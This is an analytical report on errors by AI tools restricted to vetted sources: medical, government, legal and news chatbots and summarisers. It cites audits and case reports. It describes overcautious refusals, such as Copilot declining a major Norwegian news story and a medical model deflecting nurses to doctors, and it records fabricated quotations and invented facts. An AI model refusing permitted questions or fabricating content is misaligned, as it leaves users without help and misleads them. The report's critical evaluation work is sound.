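| Qwen3.5, original prompt | 16 | 59 | 1 | 75 (2.5%) |
| Qwen3.5, new prompt | 21 | 90 | 0 | 111 (3.7%) |

Given the same passages, Gemma 3n contradicted them in 91 answers and Gemma 4 in 51, although the two models are similar in size. An institution can therefore reduce these errors by choosing a different model, without changing its documents. Model size mattered less, since Gemma 4 was about as faithful as Qwen3.5.

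Ren wrote the new prompt because Gemma 4 kept telling nurses to "see a doctor". It requires concrete first steps before any advice to refer the patient, and allows the model to name standard drugs and doses. With Gemma 4, flagged refusals fell from 27 to 7, but unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. Some of the standard treatments were missing from the passages, which is unsurprising because the prompt allows the model to give them.

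The change was probably still worth making. In a separate test of the full system on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, evasive answers fell from 33% to 3%, and the share of key facts that the answers contained doubled from 14% to 28%. However, potentially harmful answers rose from 13% to 16%. About 92 more nurses would have received an answer that wasn't evasive, and about 9 more would have received a potentially harmful one. The prompt didn't have the same effect on every model. With it, Gemma 3n's flagged refusals rose from 14 to 103, and its unsupported additions also rose.

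The unfaithfulness rates are probably too low, because GPT-5 reread only the answers Lynx had flagged. When Ren had GPT-5 check 50 answers that Lynx had passed for each model and prompt, GPT-5 found many more failures. Extrapolating from these samples gives a rate of 19% for Gemma 4 with the original prompt and 27% for Gemma 3n. For Qwen3.5 with a third prompt, which produced the longest answers, the rate rises from 1% to 96%.

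Ren discounts these higher figures because they mostly reflect answer length, and considers the extra material clinically sound elaboration that happened not to be in the three passages. No clinician has checked this judgment, though it may be right. Under a strict definition of faithfulness, even sound elaboration is unsupported, and a midwife who trusts the tool because it answers from guidelines could not tell which parts came from them. The comparison between the two small models is more reliable, since Gemma 3n did worse on both measures.

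The documents and the search caused other failures. The collection had no relevant passage for 3.5% of the Kenyan cases. On a separate set of questions, the search returned a complete and specific passage in its top three results about 70% of the time.

Small differences in wording could change what the search found. When a nurse's question described a pregnant patient with "severe nausea", the search found a section on treatment, and the answer named several suitable drugs. When the question called the same condition "hyperemesis gravidarum", the search returned a definition and a study exercise asking students to find out the treatment. The answer then said that the patient would receive "an antiemetic", without naming one. The textbook had been approved as a whole, including pages that were never meant to guide treatment.

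Overall, the guidelines didn't make Gemma 4's answers more complete. With the new prompt, the model gave 33% of the key facts without retrieved passages and 28% with them, and the rate of harmful answers was about 16% either way. Ren keeps the retrieval mainly because it lets a nurse trace an answer to a page. MAM-AI is still a prototype, and a planned field test did not take place, so these results don't show what would happen in a clinic.

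### More favourable medical results

Guideline-based tools can do well when the guideline contains the answer, as in the German oral surgery benchmark. However, the certified neurology chatbot still gave inadequate answers to many of its guideline questions.

An assistant that makes mistakes can still improve care. Ren cites work by Korom and colleagues (2025) on a language-model assistant that reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment across tens of thousands of visits to Kenyan clinics. The assistant advised clinicians, who could ignore a bad suggestion. The result concerns AI support in general, so it is limited evidence about closed collections, but it is relevant because busy clinicians often have no help without an imperfect tool.

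A tool can also avoid synthesis errors by showing vetted medical content directly, with no model writing anything. The Safe Delivery App gives birth attendants a fixed library of text, animations and videos that works offline. In a randomised trial in Ethiopia that Ren also cites, the app more than doubled their skill in managing severe bleeding after birth. However, a fixed library can't answer questions that users phrase in their own words.

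### New York's business chatbot

In the fall of 2023, New York City released its MyCity chatbot, which contractors built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to help business owners check the city's rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts 2024 tests by reporters from The Markup and another newsroom, THE CITY. The chatbot answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. It suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

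City officials had known the risk of a chatbot giving wrong answers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, discussing a lawsuit against Air Canada over a chatbot's wrong answer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," he told a panel. Offenhartz's *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024), written for the Associated Press, reported that the city still had its chatbot on its official website days after the reporters published their findings.

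The city then added warnings not to treat the answers as legal advice, improved some of them, and apparently limited the questions that the chatbot would answer. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. Building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. By February 4, the city had taken it down.

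The wrong answers alone don't show what caused them. The chatbot may have said shops could refuse cash because its search missed the relevant page, because it found one from before 2020, or because the model relied on general knowledge, as many other places in the United States do allow shops to refuse cash. Each cause would have needed a different fix, but an institution can add warnings and narrow the range of questions without knowing the cause.

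### GOV.UK Chat

The British government tested its chatbot for much longer before releasing it, and published results along the way. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes a 2023 pilot to which the agency invited 1,000 people. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 and retrieved whole pages of GOV.UK. Its answers were not accurate enough for a government website, and reviewers found a few hallucinations, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The chatbot could not answer some questions because the relevant page was too long for it to process.

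Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two later public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. In the app, the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to these answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate one and 12 got none.

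Assessors also mark incomplete answers as inaccurate, so the 9 inaccurate answers are not all hallucinations. The post reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular consumer assistants on questions about government. This would support the weak form of the claim, but the post gives no scores for those assistants.

The developers changed nearly every part of the system between the first pilot and the last:

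- For the search, they began splitting pages into sections and reordering the results.
- For unclear questions, they had the chatbot ask the user to clarify, after noticing in the web pilot that such questions often got no answer.
- For the writing, they revised the instructions to the model and replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's.
- For gaps in the guidance, they had the chatbot give a partial answer and point to the closest page.

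The Government Digital Service credits the changes to the writing stage with significant gains in accuracy, but it hasn't published how much each change contributed. The collection was GOV.UK's own guidance throughout, so the improvement from 76% to 90% came mainly from better searching, writing and models. This is good evidence that many errors remain after a tool is restricted to a vetted collection, and that other improvements can reduce them.

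Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot handled more than 15,000 questions in the first weeks after its quiet release in March 2026, with the same performance as in the pilot. At that level of performance, about 1,300 of the questions would have received an inaccurate or incomplete answer if all of them had been within the chatbot's scope.

### Outside tests of GOV.UK Chat on tax

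LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from a British group that publishes tax guidance, describes several questions the group asked the chatbot in May. The chatbot correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest does not by itself require a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it said no capital gains tax would be due. The tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe a large sum.

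Another answer was true only under an assumption the chatbot had not checked. A user with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they would have to repay their winter fuel payment, and the answer began with a confident "No". The £35,000 threshold applies to total income, so a few thousand pounds from other sources would change the answer. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but people who read only the first line would miss this. LITRG's impression was that the chatbot was less than 90% accurate on tax, though LITRG tried far fewer questions than the government did.

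According to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026), The Times reported that the tax expert Dan Neidle had found similar faults. One concerned tax-free childcare, which parents lose if their income is above £100,000. The chatbot's answer left out this limit, and the chatbot didn't ask about the user's income, as Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* points out. Its designers had built it to ask clarifying questions, but that feature responds to ambiguous wording, and a clearly worded question can still leave out a fact that the answer depends on.

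The consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot about tax on rental income. The answer was correct but omitted new digital reporting rules for landlords. When the Which? reporter then asked about those rules directly, the chatbot explained them in detail, with the right thresholds and dates. The collection therefore contained current information on the rules, but either the first search had not returned it or the model had left it out.

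When the same reporter asked about reducing the inheritance tax on an estate, the chatbot refused the first two questions. On the third attempt, its final check blocked an answer as possibly unclear, misleading or too close to professional advice. Blocking the answer may have prevented a mistake. Anyone who follows a wrong answer still owes the tax and may have to pay a penalty. Which? thinks it unlikely that users could use the chatbot's error as an excuse, because the app repeatedly tells them to check the guidance.

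### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses GPT-4o to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the cases. Errors are easier to trace here than in tools that search for sources, because the model works only from the transcript. Any mismatch between the transcript and the summary must have arisen when GPT-4o wrote the summary.

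Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported in October 2026 that 9% of the summaries in the Home Office's own pilot were inaccurate or lacked information, and that the evaluators removed them from the pilot. The ministry gave the tool to all its asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Spot checks since then have found higher error rates than in the pilot, but experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries between April and July.

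Open Rights Group campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, but the 9% is the government's figure. It includes omissions as well as errors, so the share of summaries that misstate something is probably lower. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might do much better. But an omission can harm an asylum seeker as much as an error, and the ministry doesn't tell applicants when it has used AI to summarise their interviews.

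### What testers outside the company cannot see

Most of these results describe products that no longer exist in the same form. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing even while they were testing it, and could not tell whether the cause was a new model or LexisNexis's own engineering. A vendor can also correct the particular answers that testers publish without fixing the underlying problem. (GOV.UK Chat's developers say they can't do this, because any change has to work across the whole site.)

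Restricted access keeps the tests small. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries, so the researchers had to paste in each question by hand and read every answer. They also could not draw a representative sample of questions, because only the vendors know what lawyers ask. A vendor can therefore dismiss any outside result as unrepresentative without publishing a representative set of questions.

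Outside testers struggle most to establish why an answer was wrong. They can compare it with the documents that the tool lists, but they can't see the instructions or the exact passages that the model received. If the necessary sentence never reached the model, a search failure can look like a misreading. Ren was able to separate the two by giving every model the same good passages. LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and the British government could run the same test on their own tools, using real questions from their users, and repeat it whenever they change the model.

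## Audits of AI assistants told to use named news publishers

Publishers know what their own articles say, so they can spot a misreading more easily than outsiders who test legal or government tools. In 2025, the BBC and then a group of 22 public broadcasters published audits of popular AI assistants. Journalists asked the assistants about the news, told them to use the journalists' own outlet where possible, and graded the answers.

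### The BBC's audit

In December 2024, the BBC put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It gave the assistants access to its website for the test and prompted them to use BBC News articles (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists who knew each subject then reviewed the 362 answers.

Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) gives the main results:

- 51% of all answers had a significant issue of some kind.
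- 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates.
- 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the article at all.

The second and third figures are more relevant to vetted sources than the first, because they concern answers that named a reputable article. For example, according to Tech.co's *Study*, Gemini misrepresented the BBC's reporting on health advice to smokers, and Perplexity described events in the Middle East in emotive words that were not in the BBC stories it cited. Pete Archer, who runs the BBC's work on generative AI, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy, but perhaps not as much as it found.

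### Twenty-two broadcasters

The BBC then repeated the audit with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 questions. Each prompt began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible" (DW is Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster).

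The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers did not choose them to make the assistants fail. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated a problem as significant if it would materially affect the answer, for instance an inaccuracy that could mislead the reader.

Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The table gives the percentage of each assistant's answers with a significant problem. The last three rows come from the report's raw counts, and the row for facts leaves out errors in quotations.

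| Significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 |
| Sourcing | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 |
| Facts | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Quotations, if the answer had any | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 |
| Context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 |

Gemini did by far the worst overall, yet it had the fewest significant factual errors. This is because the sourcing score counts answers with no links as well as claims that the cited page doesn't support, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page. Missing links are a serious problem for anyone who wants to check an answer, but they don't show that Gemini misread an article. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant problem falls from 45% to about 34%.

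In 54% of its answers, Gemini also credited the requested broadcaster, with a phrase such as "according to RTVE", but linked to another outlet or to nothing. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini listed causes "according to CBC News", but none of its five sources was from CBC. The EBU suspects that the request at the start of the prompt caused this. If so, asking a model to use a trusted publisher can lead it to name that publisher in an answer that doesn't draw on the publisher's journalism.

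Answers about simple facts had fewer problems than answers about complicated or fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those on the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup.

### Misreporting the broadcasters' own journalism

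In 15% of the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's own content, the assistant made significant errors while citing that content, including errors in quotations. This is the result most directly relevant to vetted collections. The four assistants had similar rates of these errors but differed more on sourcing.

Not all of these were synthesis errors. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the failures into 38 types, from fabricated facts to an over-confident tone. One type is "lack of fidelity to sources", which is close to a synthesis error. Another is out-of-date information, which is often a source error. The EBU hasn't published how often each type occurred, so the 15% can't be divided between them, but its examples include both:

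| What the assistant wrote | What the cited source said | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024 (ChatGPT, for the Belgian broadcaster VRT) | Researchers recorded 219 events but studied only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those | Synthesis |
| Police reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration (ChatGPT, for the BBC) | The new investigation began during his appeal | Synthesis |
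| NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history (Copilot, for Czech Radio) | A politician said so in an interview | Synthesis |
| NATO has 30 members and Sweden has not yet joined (Copilot, for CBC) | The same, in an article from 2023 | Source |

In the first example, every number is correct, but ChatGPT's sentence means that climate change intensified 11% of the events that researchers had studied. The source's figure is 86%. The answer about NATO's guarantees leaves out the speaker, as the tools in Hagar and colleagues' test did when they reported the senator's opinion of TikTok.

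Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity changed a union leader's words from "savage pay cuts" in the BBC article it cited to "drastic pay reductions", but kept the quotation marks. The same answer contained two other quotations, from the union and the city council, that the BBC could not find anywhere. Software that searched the cited articles for the exact words would have caught all three.

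### A comedy sketch as evidence

On 4 June 2025, Radio France told Gemini to use Radio France sources and asked whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute. Gemini's answer contained so many faults that the EBU analysed it line by line in its report.

Gemini based the first half of its answer on "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical radio segment, without mentioning that it was satire. It reported a lewd joke about Musk's right arm as though it were testimony, and concluded from the segment that Musk had "allegedly" given the salute.

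Gemini also changed a quotation. In Radio France's transcript, the joke is that the gesture "wasn't" a Nazi hello. Gemini put this in the present tense and added "no, no" at the end. Its link for all of this led to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information.

For the second half, Gemini relied on Wikipedia, again without a link, for the claim that the gesture was part of Musk's appeal to white supremacists and conspiracy theorists. The Wikipedia page attributes this claim to "some media outlets" and cites a paywalled article in *Le Monde*, so a reader without a subscription could not have traced the claim further.

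Stricter control of the sources would have fixed only some of these problems. A filter that admitted only Radio France would have kept out Wikipedia and the *Telegraph*, but not the sketch, which is Radio France's own work. Somebody would have had to review the collection piece by piece, or at least separate news from comedy, to exclude the sketch. Even a perfect review would not have prevented the altered quotation, because the transcript was correct.

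Approving a publisher is therefore different from approving its content for a particular use. Other broadcasters found similar problems:

- Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", on the strength of a BBC article from 2006.
- The German broadcaster ARD found assistants citing the comments in its user forums instead of its news reports.
- Perplexity answered another of Radio France's questions, about why people hate Tesla, partly from a satirical column, with no hint that it was a joke.

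After the first audit, Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, complained that assistants do not distinguish current material from archive material or fact from opinion, Press Gazette reports. Readers of a newspaper's website can tell these apart by the date, section and tone. An institution that loads its archive into a retrieval system needs to label its material accordingly and use a model that takes the labels into account.

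### Almost no refusals

The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), including extra questions that some broadcasters added on local matters, compared with 3% in the BBC's first audit. By contrast, the system limited to a closed archive in Iceland mostly declined to answer when its articles lacked the information.

Some of the answers made unsupported claims when the assistant should have said it didn't know. Perplexity found nothing about a Nazi salute on 1tv.ge, the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, and concluded that, "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". Perplexity had misreported a lack of coverage as a denial by GPB.

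Assistants also wrongly said that information was unavailable. ChatGPT told the German broadcaster ZDF that it had no information on the World Cup, although ZDF had covered it. Some refusals were also unjustified. Copilot declined to explain the Frosta case, in which a Norwegian doctor is accused of abusing patients, though it was one of the biggest stories in Norway and the national broadcaster, NRK, had reported on it at length.

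### What the audits can and cannot establish

The audits are good evidence that popular assistants distorted reputable journalism when people asked ordinary questions, but weaker evidence about closed collections, because the prompt only asked the assistants to prefer a source. About 18% of the answers in the second audit didn't refer to the broadcaster. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers and found that 58% were from Wikipedia. Radio-Canada's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which may have affected what ChatGPT would use. The Icelandic experiment also found that naming preferred sites in a prompt had a limited effect.

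The broadcasters also did not ask the same questions without requesting a trusted outlet, so it is impossible to tell whether the request made the answers better or worse.

The test was in one respect easier for the assistants than everyday use, because many broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their websites lifted the blocks while they collected the answers. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* describes a report by IPPR, a British think tank, that found the BBC missing from the news sources ChatGPT used. Outside the test, someone who asks for BBC reporting may get an answer that uses none of it.

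The graders were also not neutral. They did not know which assistant had written an answer, but they knew which publisher's journalism it was supposed to represent, and their employers want regulators to hold AI companies to account. Some of their complaints were picky. For example, the Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT called some climate measures "positive steps", because readers might think this was NOS's view.

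The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Some of the difference may come from how well the assistants handle each language, and some from how strictly each newsroom marked, despite shared training and a second check of every significant problem. The specific errors are stronger evidence than the percentages, because anyone with the article can confirm that a quotation isn't in it. Few users would do so, though, as journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

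### Changes since the first audit

The BBC took part in both rounds, so its results give a rough measure of progress over six months. The table shows the percentage of answers with a significant problem.

| BBC results | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51 | 37 |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 31 | 25 |
| Context | 22 | 13 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12 | 3 |

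The overall fall is too large to be chance, but the six-point fall in accuracy problems could be. With samples of this size, a difference that large would arise about a tenth of the time even if nothing had changed. Most of that fall came from Gemini, which improved from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The assistants evidently got better at presenting the news, with fewer stray opinions and more links, but had not yet clearly improved at reporting it correctly.

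The first round also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which should do better than the free ones. But the second round had fewer questions about breaking news, which should have made it easier.

Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* reports that OpenAI responded to the first audit by saying it helps 300 million weekly users find good content through summaries, quotations and clear links. OpenAI also said it had worked with partners to make its citations more accurate. Better citations would help a reader find the article but would not stop a model from rewriting a quotation. Reuters asked the companies to comment on the second audit, and its story in The Express Tribune (2025) mentions an earlier statement on Gemini's website that welcomes feedback.

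All these results come from old models. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and OpenAI had replaced that model as the default before the second report came out. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the audit since. In July 2026, it was still citing the October 2025 figures at a United Nations event in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The EBU concedes in its report that the method takes too much of journalists' time to serve as a regular benchmark.

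Two tests from 2026 suggest that newer assistants are better, though on different tasks. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes one of them, NPR's propaganda test, which required a model to recognise a false story. The broadcasters instead tested whether a model could repeat a true one.

In the other test, reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But chatbots presented outdated facts as current, as they had in the broadcasters' audit. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

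Full Fact also found that a chatbot's answer to the same question could change over the ten weeks. The broadcasters collected each answer only once, so Gemini might have answered Radio France quite differently the next day. Their totals are less affected by this variation because they cover thousands of answers, but a publisher that tests an assistant on only a handful of its own stories could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

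## Case reports from AI news summaries

The broadcasters in those audits tested other companies' assistants. Publishers have also built their own summarising tools, and Apple built one into the iPhone that rewrites publishers' alerts. Most of these systems worked only from professional journalism, often the publisher's own, so their sources were unlikely to be planted or disreputable. Reporters and unions have described the failures in enough detail to show what each system received and, in several cases, where the error probably came from. But nobody graded a representative sample of the output, so the cases are better evidence of how errors arise than of how often they occur.

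### Politico's invented lobbyists

Politico, an American political news company, sells a "Pro" service to lobbyists and other people who follow policy for a living. In March 2025, it gave these subscribers Report Builder, a tool it developed with the company CapitolAI. The tool writes a report on any policy subject they type in. Politico advertises the reports as "sourced exclusively" from its archive of more than a million news articles, analyses and legislative texts, with links to the sources for each paragraph.

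A staff member asked Politico's AI tool what the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, two groups that don't exist, were lobbying Congress about. According to the answer, reproduced in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025), the basket weavers were worried that a data privacy proposal in a House committee would override state laws and leave enforcement to government agencies. The plumbers supposedly backed the No Tax on Tips Act, Senator Ted Cruz's bill to let people deduct up to $25,000 in tips from their taxable income, on the grounds that plumbers often receive tips.

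The bill and the committee's work on privacy were real, and Politico had presumably reported both correctly. The tool fabricated the groups' interest in them, even though it was drawing on a vetted archive. The paragraph on the basket weavers included a citation, but a reader who followed it may well have found an accurate article about the privacy proposal, and would have caught the error only by noticing that the article didn't mention the guild.

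The question falsely assumed that the groups existed. A search by meaning returns the closest passages in the archive, even if none are very close. Here those were probably articles about lobbying and current bills. The model then had real policy details, two names from the user and an instruction to write a report. Politico hasn't published how the tool works, so this is a reconstruction, but it fits the answer well. Software could have caught the mistake by checking whether the names in the question appeared in the retrieved passages.

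No lobbyist would have asked that trick question in earnest, but a subscriber could easily ask what a real trade association thinks of a bill on which it has taken no position. Politico's sample prompts include questions about who the key stakeholders on a topic are and where they stand, and about what an industry is doing in response to a policy. A made-up answer to one of those would be much harder to spot than a made-up guild of basket weavers.

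The Washington Post designed its first chatbot, which answered questions about climate change from the paper's own reporting, so that it could reply that it didn't know. Vineet Khosla, the Post's chief technology officer, said in Nieman Lab's *Why “Sorry, I don’t know” is sometimes the best answer* (2024) that Google might regard such a reply as a failure, but the Post considered it a success.

### An old answer on abortion

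Another of Politico's reports said Indiana Republicans were considering a special session on abortion in view of "the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade". The Supreme Court had overturned *Roe* in June 2022, nearly three years before the tool's launch, and Indiana's legislature held its special session that summer. PEN Guild (2025), the union of Politico's journalists, lists this among the tool's major errors and describes it as a claim that *Roe* was still the law.

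The sentence reads like a fair summary of an article from May or June 2022, after Politico had published the court's leaked draft opinion and before the final decision. If so, this was a source error, from an article that was correct when written. A news archive has to keep such articles, much as a legal database has to keep overruled cases, so to avoid the error, the search would have had to favour later coverage or the model would have had to give the article's date. The cause may not have been an outdated article, though, since one of the legal tools made a similar mistake about *Roe* while citing articles on its reversal. Tani reports that Politico's product team later corrected this error and some others.

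### Politico's defence, and the end of the tool

Politico told Tani that subscribers had requested a customisable summary of its content more than any other feature, that they were thrilled with the early results, and that the tool was still a work in progress. Its leaders had also compared the tool to a search engine for existing reporting. That comparison is weak because a search engine would have shown the Indiana article with its date and found nothing about the basket weavers. The comparison also fits poorly with the company's advertising, which calls the reports "stakeholder-ready" as soon as the tool generates them.

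The union took the company to arbitration, with a hearing in July 2025. Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, testified that newsroom standards should not apply to Report Builder because it sits "outside the newsroom". He said that product staff and engineers built it and that editors don't review its output. Asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles, he said no, because the information "does not reflect reality" (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). He added that a report is "not an article" anyway (MediaPost, *AI Fail Politico Tool Generates Factual Errors*). Because he was testifying for management, his admission is stronger evidence of the errors than the union's complaints are.

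The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. PEN Guild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) quotes his finding that the tool's 500-word reports cited journalists' work, contained "glaring errors" and misinterpretations, and were not reviewed by an editor. The ruling also covered Live Summaries, an AI feature that had posted unedited coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage.

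Ponsford (2025) reports in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* that Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision but that the company had to adapt quickly to a changing industry. In May 2026, after months of negotiation, the company agreed to shut Report Builder down and not to revive Live Summaries, according to PEN Guild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The dispute was about a contract that required notice, bargaining and human oversight. The arbitrator did not measure an error rate, and the closure doesn't show that engineers could not have fixed the tool.

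### The Washington Post's personalised podcasts

Report Builder had to search a huge archive, so some of its failures may have begun with the search. The Washington Post's Your Personal Podcast, released in the paper's app in December 2025, had a simpler task. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, the software picks about four top stories to suit the listener, and two synthetic hosts chat about each one for less than two minutes. Bailey Kattleman, the paper's head of product and design, told Chappell (2025), in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, that the podcast draws only on Post journalism. One language model turns an article into a short script, a second checks the script for accuracy, and the software joins the scripts.

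Staff found many errors in the podcasts within two days of the release. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, lists mispronunciations, misattributed and invented quotations, and added commentary. In some cases, the podcast presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position. These were synthesis errors, because the model had the right article and the article was sound. The second model evidently failed to stop them.

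Tani relied on four people at the Post and on internal messages. *The Post's A.I. 'Disaster'* (Darcy, 2025), which draws on staff messages, also describes quotations that the software appeared to have fabricated. The Post's head of standards called the errors "frustrating for all of us". However, Tani doesn't reproduce any of the invented quotations, so outsiders can't compare them with the articles.

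The Post had tested the scripts before the release. In three rounds of tests, between 68% and 84% of them failed, according to Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*. It would be easy to conclude that the model made things up in more than two-thirds of its scripts, but the tests didn't measure that:

- Testers from the newsroom judged whether a script was publishable, so a clumsy sentence or a misleading emphasis could fail it as well as an invented quotation.
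- The Post told testers to fail a script if they were in doubt, because it wanted as complete a list of problems as possible.
- A single fault could fail a whole script. If a script had 20 sentences, and each had a 5.5% chance of containing something that a tester would reject, about 68% of scripts would fail.

The share of scripts with fabrications could therefore have been far lower, but the newsroom's testers still thought most of the scripts unfit to publish. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much "without introducing more risk". The product team recommended releasing the podcast anyway, with a label warning of possible errors.

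A Post spokesperson replied that digital products normally go through a test stage, that the podcast was clearly labelled as being in one, and that only successful products are fully launched. Khosla had described the underlying disagreement in an interview recorded before the release (Morrissey, *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy*). He said that technology companies don't regard getting something slightly wrong as the end of the world, but people in the media often do.

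The Post's union objected, asking why the paper, which corrects errors in its articles, should accept a lower standard for the podcast. Personalisation makes corrections harder because two listeners may have heard different scripts about the same story. The app instead advises listeners to check the podcast against the original articles, but few people will do that while driving.

The Post kept the product. Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs* reports that in early 2026 the paper laid off more than a third of its employees, including nearly all its audio staff, and cancelled its flagship human-made podcast. It was still experimenting with personalised AI podcasts in May, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026).

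### Apple's rewritten alerts

Apple's system had even less to read. In late 2024, newer iPhones began using a small language model to condense a stack of alerts from one app into a line or two. The model saw only the alerts, which are often just a headline, and the summary appeared beside the publisher's logo. In December, the BBC complained to Apple that one of these summaries had falsely reported the suicide attempt of a murder suspect. Other false summaries came from alerts by the BBC and the *New York Times*:

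| What the summary reported | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Luigi Mangione, accused of killing a health insurance executive, had shot himself | He was in custody and had not shot himself |
| Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest |
| Luke Littler had won the world darts championship | He had won his semi-final, and the final was still to come |
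| Rafael Nadal had come out as gay | A Brazilian tennis player had |

The publishers had reported the events correctly, so these were all synthesis errors. The summary with the error about Mangione combined three BBC stories and got the other two right.

Apple first promised to make clearer which alerts its software had written. In January 2025, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. They returned that September in the iPhone software update iOS 26, but users have to turn them on, and a warning says that summarising may change the meaning of a headline. Apple gave no error rate for the new version, so users can't tell from the warning whether the model had improved.

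### Bloomberg and the Daily Beast

In January 2025, Bloomberg, the financial news company, began putting three AI-written bullet points at the top of its articles. Its journalists could remove any summary before or after publication. By the end of March, the company had corrected at least three dozen summaries, the *New York Times* reported. One gave the wrong timing for President Trump's tariffs. Another failed to distinguish actively managed funds from passive ones, so its figures were wrong.

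These summaries were worse than the stories they were based on, though John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, had written that an AI summary is only as good as its story. Bloomberg replied that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards, and that it published thousands of articles a day. This is the best figure any publisher here has given, and the only one for a tool the newsroom controls.

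The 99% figure is hard to reconcile with the three dozen corrections. If Bloomberg had summarised 1,000 articles a day, a 1% failure rate would have produced about 730 substandard summaries in those ten weeks, or 20 for every one it corrected. Journalists may have removed most of the bad ones before readers saw them, many may have failed on style and needed no correction, or some errors may have gone unnoticed. Bloomberg didn't explain how it arrived at the figure, and its failure rate can't be compared with benchmark rates because benchmarks use harder texts and define failure differently.

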